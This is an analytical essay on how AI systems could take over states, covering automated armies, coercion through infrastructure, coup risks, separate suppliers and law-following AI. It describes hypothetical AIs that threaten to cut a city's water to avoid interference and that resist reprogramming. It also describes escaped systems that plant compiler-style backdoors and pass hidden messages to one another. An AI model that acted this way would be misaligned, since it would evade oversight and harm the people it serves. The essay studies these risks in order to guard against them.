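Commanders also depend on civilian companies for battlefield information and to transmit their orders. In 2022, by his own account, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite internet service around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine's army kept fighting, but a private supplier had decided where one of its operations could take place.

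Machines might also take over command. In another interview by Rodriguez, a guest argued that AI will change armies more by coordinating them than by giving them drones. Armies have squads, platoons and companies largely because no human commander can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. An AI system that could do so might decide where each soldier went, even if every soldier were still human. The soldiers could still refuse, but each would know only her own small part of the plan.

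Private groups can have weapons too. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) lists "self-built hard power", in which a private group develops its own AI-controlled forces, as a threat separate from a military coup. In June 2023, the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, seized an army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow before its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, made a deal and turned it back. Prigozhin had spent months complaining that the defence ministry wasn't giving him enough ammunition, a dependence that a company with its own automated factories could avoid.

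### Coercion without an army

Whoever controls electricity, water, food or payments can force people to comply without pointing a weapon at them. Whether this works depends largely on how quickly people can get back what was cut off.

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply and threatens to cut it off unless the government leaves the AI alone. The city has three days of stored water. The government can refuse if soldiers can seize the pumps in one day and engineers can restart them by hand the next. But if nobody has run the pumps by hand for 20 years and restarting them takes three weeks, the threat may work even though the government has the only army in the country.

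In December 2015, Russian hackers opened circuit breakers in western Ukraine and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Technicians drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. The hackers would have had far more leverage if technicians could operate the grid only through the hacked computers.

Whoever controls payments can put pressure on particular people. In February 2022, the Canadian government authorised banks to freeze accounts linked to protesters whose trucks were blocking the streets of Ottawa. Banks froze more than 200 accounts, but police still had to clear the streets. An AI system that ran a country's payment network could cut off money to generals, soldiers and the companies that feed them. A government could respond by issuing cash and ration cards if it had printed them in advance.

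The most extreme threat Shulman discussed with Patel is an AI system able to kill most people with a disease. Such a system would deal with governments as one nuclear power deals with another. A government might have a loyal air force and know exactly where the data centres are, but still not dare to bomb them.

At Christiano's 2023 talk, an audience member asked whether people were already in this position, since a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed. Christiano thought that was plausible. He said the striking claim was that misaligned AI systems might want to take over, not that people could die if the machines they depend on failed.

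These examples add conditions to the claim that people can reverse other losses while they command superior force, but don't refute it. Soldiers have to know where to go and get there before the damage is done, and someone has to be able to run what they capture.

### Taking one part of the story away

We can test what an ending depends on by removing one part of the story and seeing whether the ending still follows. In one hypothetical case, a country automates its economy but keeps all its soldiers and police human. In another, it automates its armed forces and police while people still run the economy.

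In *What failure looks like*, leaders discover that they have lost control when the military ignores an order. If the forces were human, the story wouldn't end as Christiano told it, because the soldiers would presumably obey. AI systems in factories and ministries might still disobey, but the government could send soldiers to shut them down.

The problem could return in another form if automated suppliers stopped delivering to the army. In late August 1944, General George Patton's tanks halted in eastern France because they had run out of fuel, even though his troops were loyal. Soldiers with full depots might need only a week to retake the refineries and warehouses, but with nearly empty depots they might not reach them.

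If the forces are automated but the economy still depends on human workers, the machines can still ignore the order. They would need those workers to supply electricity, ammunition and spare parts. The workers could refuse, but the machines could force them to work. In 1944, Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war in its economy, most of them there against their will. Many worked slowly and some sabotaged what they made, but they kept the war effort going. German overseers knew what the work should look like, whereas a drone guarding a turbine hall might not recognise sabotage. Even so, humans probably lose control if the machines seize the power stations before their own batteries run down.

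The results are reversed for *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. If only the economy is automated, its factories can still make weapons that human inspectors don't recognise, and its sensors can still show the generals that all is well. Human soldiers are just more people for the machines to deceive, stop or kill. A large army might make this slower and bloodier, but the story would still end the same way.

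If only the armed forces are automated, people still make the cameras, lay the cables and know what each factory is for. Drones might let an enemy take a city while reporting that it was safe, as they do in one of the story's war games, but residents could still phone someone. The country could lose a war this way, but some reports of trouble would still reach people.

The ignored order therefore depends on automated forces, and the 2021 ending depends on an automated economy. The comparison still favours the military answer, because machines with weapons might seize an economy in days. Machines that run an economy must first make weapons, cut off supplies or deceive people, which gives people more time to notice.

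A country that had automated only its industry or only its army probably wouldn't stay that way. One with automated industry could build an automated army cheaply, and its generals would want one. A small country with an automated army but human-run industry might stay that way longer if it imported its drones, but the foreign factories that made them would then matter as much as its own.

### Keeping the forces human

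Keeping human soldiers is the obvious remedy for a machine army that ignores orders, but they might lose to a rival's machines. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that in a world with many robots, security forces that did not depend on AI would be "pretty close to just disarmament and banning war". He hoped people would ban war, but thought they would also need a way to stop anyone who broke the ban.

To show how much the quality of weapons can matter, he recalled that Iraqi losses in the opening battles of America's two wars with Iraq were roughly 100 times American losses, and he credited much of the difference to smarter, better-aimed weapons. This was a rough figure from memory, and American forces had many other advantages. But a defence minister who believed even part of this argument would be reluctant to send human soldiers against an army of machines.

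A country a year or two ahead of its rivals can decide not to build an army that might overthrow it, because it still has what Shulman called "breathing room". Once the others catch up, each may fear that waiting would leave it helpless. Restraint is therefore easiest for the leading country while it is well ahead, but that may also be when the danger looks most remote, because nobody has built the machines yet.

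A cheaper version would keep human troops only to disable the country's own machines, while the government automated everything it used against foreign enemies. The troops would need weapons that work without a network, their own stores of fuel and food, and practice at shutting down data centres and depots. But the force would have to grow with the number of machines it might face, and if the economy kept doubling its robots, there would soon be too many for the troops to disable.

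Human troops also can't disable weapons they don't know about. Shulman mentioned that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed about 50,000 people. The Soviet government had signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons and hid much of the work inside an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation, Biopreparat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A fully automated weapons factory might have no human staff who could defect.

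### Separate suppliers for separate forces

A government could buy AI from different companies for its army, its police and the guards around its parliament. If the army's machines ignored an order, the others might still be able to disarm them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building machines that refuse to help with a coup, testing them for hidden loyalties, and widening access to the best systems so that a small group of plotters can't outmatch everyone else.

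Separate suppliers are much less useful if their models make the same mistakes, or if the same AI system helped write all their software. In Shulman's scenario, AI systems that have escaped control design the robots' software to be "vulnerable from the bottom up". Patel compared this to a demonstration by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. In a lecture published in 1984, Thompson described how to alter a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program. The altered compiler would add a secret password to the login program and insert the same alteration into any new compiler it produced. A programmer could read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong. Two unconnected drone companies could share a flaw like this because both had used the same compiler.

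Preventing the companies' AI systems from communicating directly doesn't help much either. Shulman suggested that the systems could leave one another messages in public web pages or scientific papers, in forms that people wouldn't recognise.

In the ignored-order story, having separate suppliers still makes it harder for the machines to succeed, because more systems have to disobey together. Separate suppliers help little in the 2021 story, where the systems all aim for the same good news.

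### Machines that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve the people they work for only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". An article in Lawfare uses an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*: a president orders SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they didn't. An AI henchman has no innate fear of punishment, so it might carry out the order if that helped the president.

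O'Keefe and colleagues think AI systems can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so programmers don't have to translate laws into fixed rules, which earlier writers often assumed would be necessary. A future agent could look up the relevant law, notice when it changed and consult a lawyer in a hard case. They want the law to impose duties on agents directly and to require developers to build agents that obey the law. Holding the owner liable for an agent's crimes might be enough for a private company, but it is a weak safeguard in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

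The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* lists reasons for using law instead of morality as the standard. Laws come from a small number of recognised sources, they are usually more precise than moral principles, and there are established ways to settle disputes about what they mean. These advantages matter to a soldier or a machine that has to decide quickly, but they are smallest in a constitutional crisis like Peru's, when the institutions that should settle the dispute are the parties to it.

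Shulman proposes settling as much as possible beforehand. He told 80,000 Hours that rival political factions should jointly test how military AI would behave in such cases, and that a large supermajority should approve its motives. He also thought courts might need to act very quickly, and that countries might hold elections more often while technology was changing fast. He conceded that arranging this would take a lot of foresight and meet great resistance.

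He also required the machine itself to resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. This may be harder to accept, because resistance to reprogramming is one of the behaviours that people worried about loss of control most want to prevent. If the machine misjudged which attempts were illegal, it would resist engineers trying to correct its mistake.

The law may also be a poor guide for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or on a vast scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a machine. The problem of scale applies to security forces too, since a police system could watch every citizen all the time using only methods that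 a court had approved one by one.

Law-following AI would help most against a human commander who gives illegal orders to machines that work as designed. It would help much less in either of Christiano's stories. In the 2019 story, an influence-seeking system would obey the law only until it no longer needed to. In the 2021 story, the systems would learn to avoid only the crimes that people would eventually discover. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect AI agents to follow the law by default, so their proposal depends on developers being able to give a machine the intended motives and check that they have succeeded.

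The most helpful remedies in the 2021 story would be civilian. Governments could keep enough engineers who understand the factories, require sensors that people can build and check without AI, and practise shutting plants down. But a country that did this alone could still fall behind its rivals, so it would also need an agreement with them.

### Could some states keep control while others lose it?

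In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Shulman imagined several closely matched centres of power, each made up of people and AI. AI takes over some of them before the rest learn to align their systems. In his example, AI systems, including robot armies, take over the United States and China from within, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army remain under human control. Human-run and AI-run states then survive side by side.

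The example suggests that a country can automate its army without losing control of it. Japan's army is as automated as its neighbours', and this may be why Japan survives. If Japan had kept only human soldiers, it would have avoided the danger of an army that ignored orders, but it might not have been able to defend itself against the AI-run states.

In a patchwork, each country would also keep or lose control separately, at least for a while. Christiano said in 2023 that he would be surprised if the first thing people saw was as extreme as AI taking over a country. If that did happen, the countries still under human control would have clear evidence of the danger and perhaps the means to act on it.

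Shulman said only that he could imagine this outcome, and he generally doubted that intermediate situations would last. A patchwork might not last, partly because AI-run states might be harder to deter. Shulman told Patel that training constantly creates and destroys copies of AI systems, so the goals that survive it may not include much concern for any single copy. An AI with such goals might accept a war that destroyed most of its country if enough machinery survived to rebuild. He thought the main obstacle was that rebuilding would take either an enormous stock of present-day equipment or much better technology.

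An AI-run state might gain power without a war by offering advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in exchange for land, workers and data centres. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that each might fear that another would accept first, and compared the offer to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Spaniards were few, and most of the people who overthrew the Aztec empire were local enemies who wanted to be rid of it. The Spaniards then gradually subjugated these allies too.
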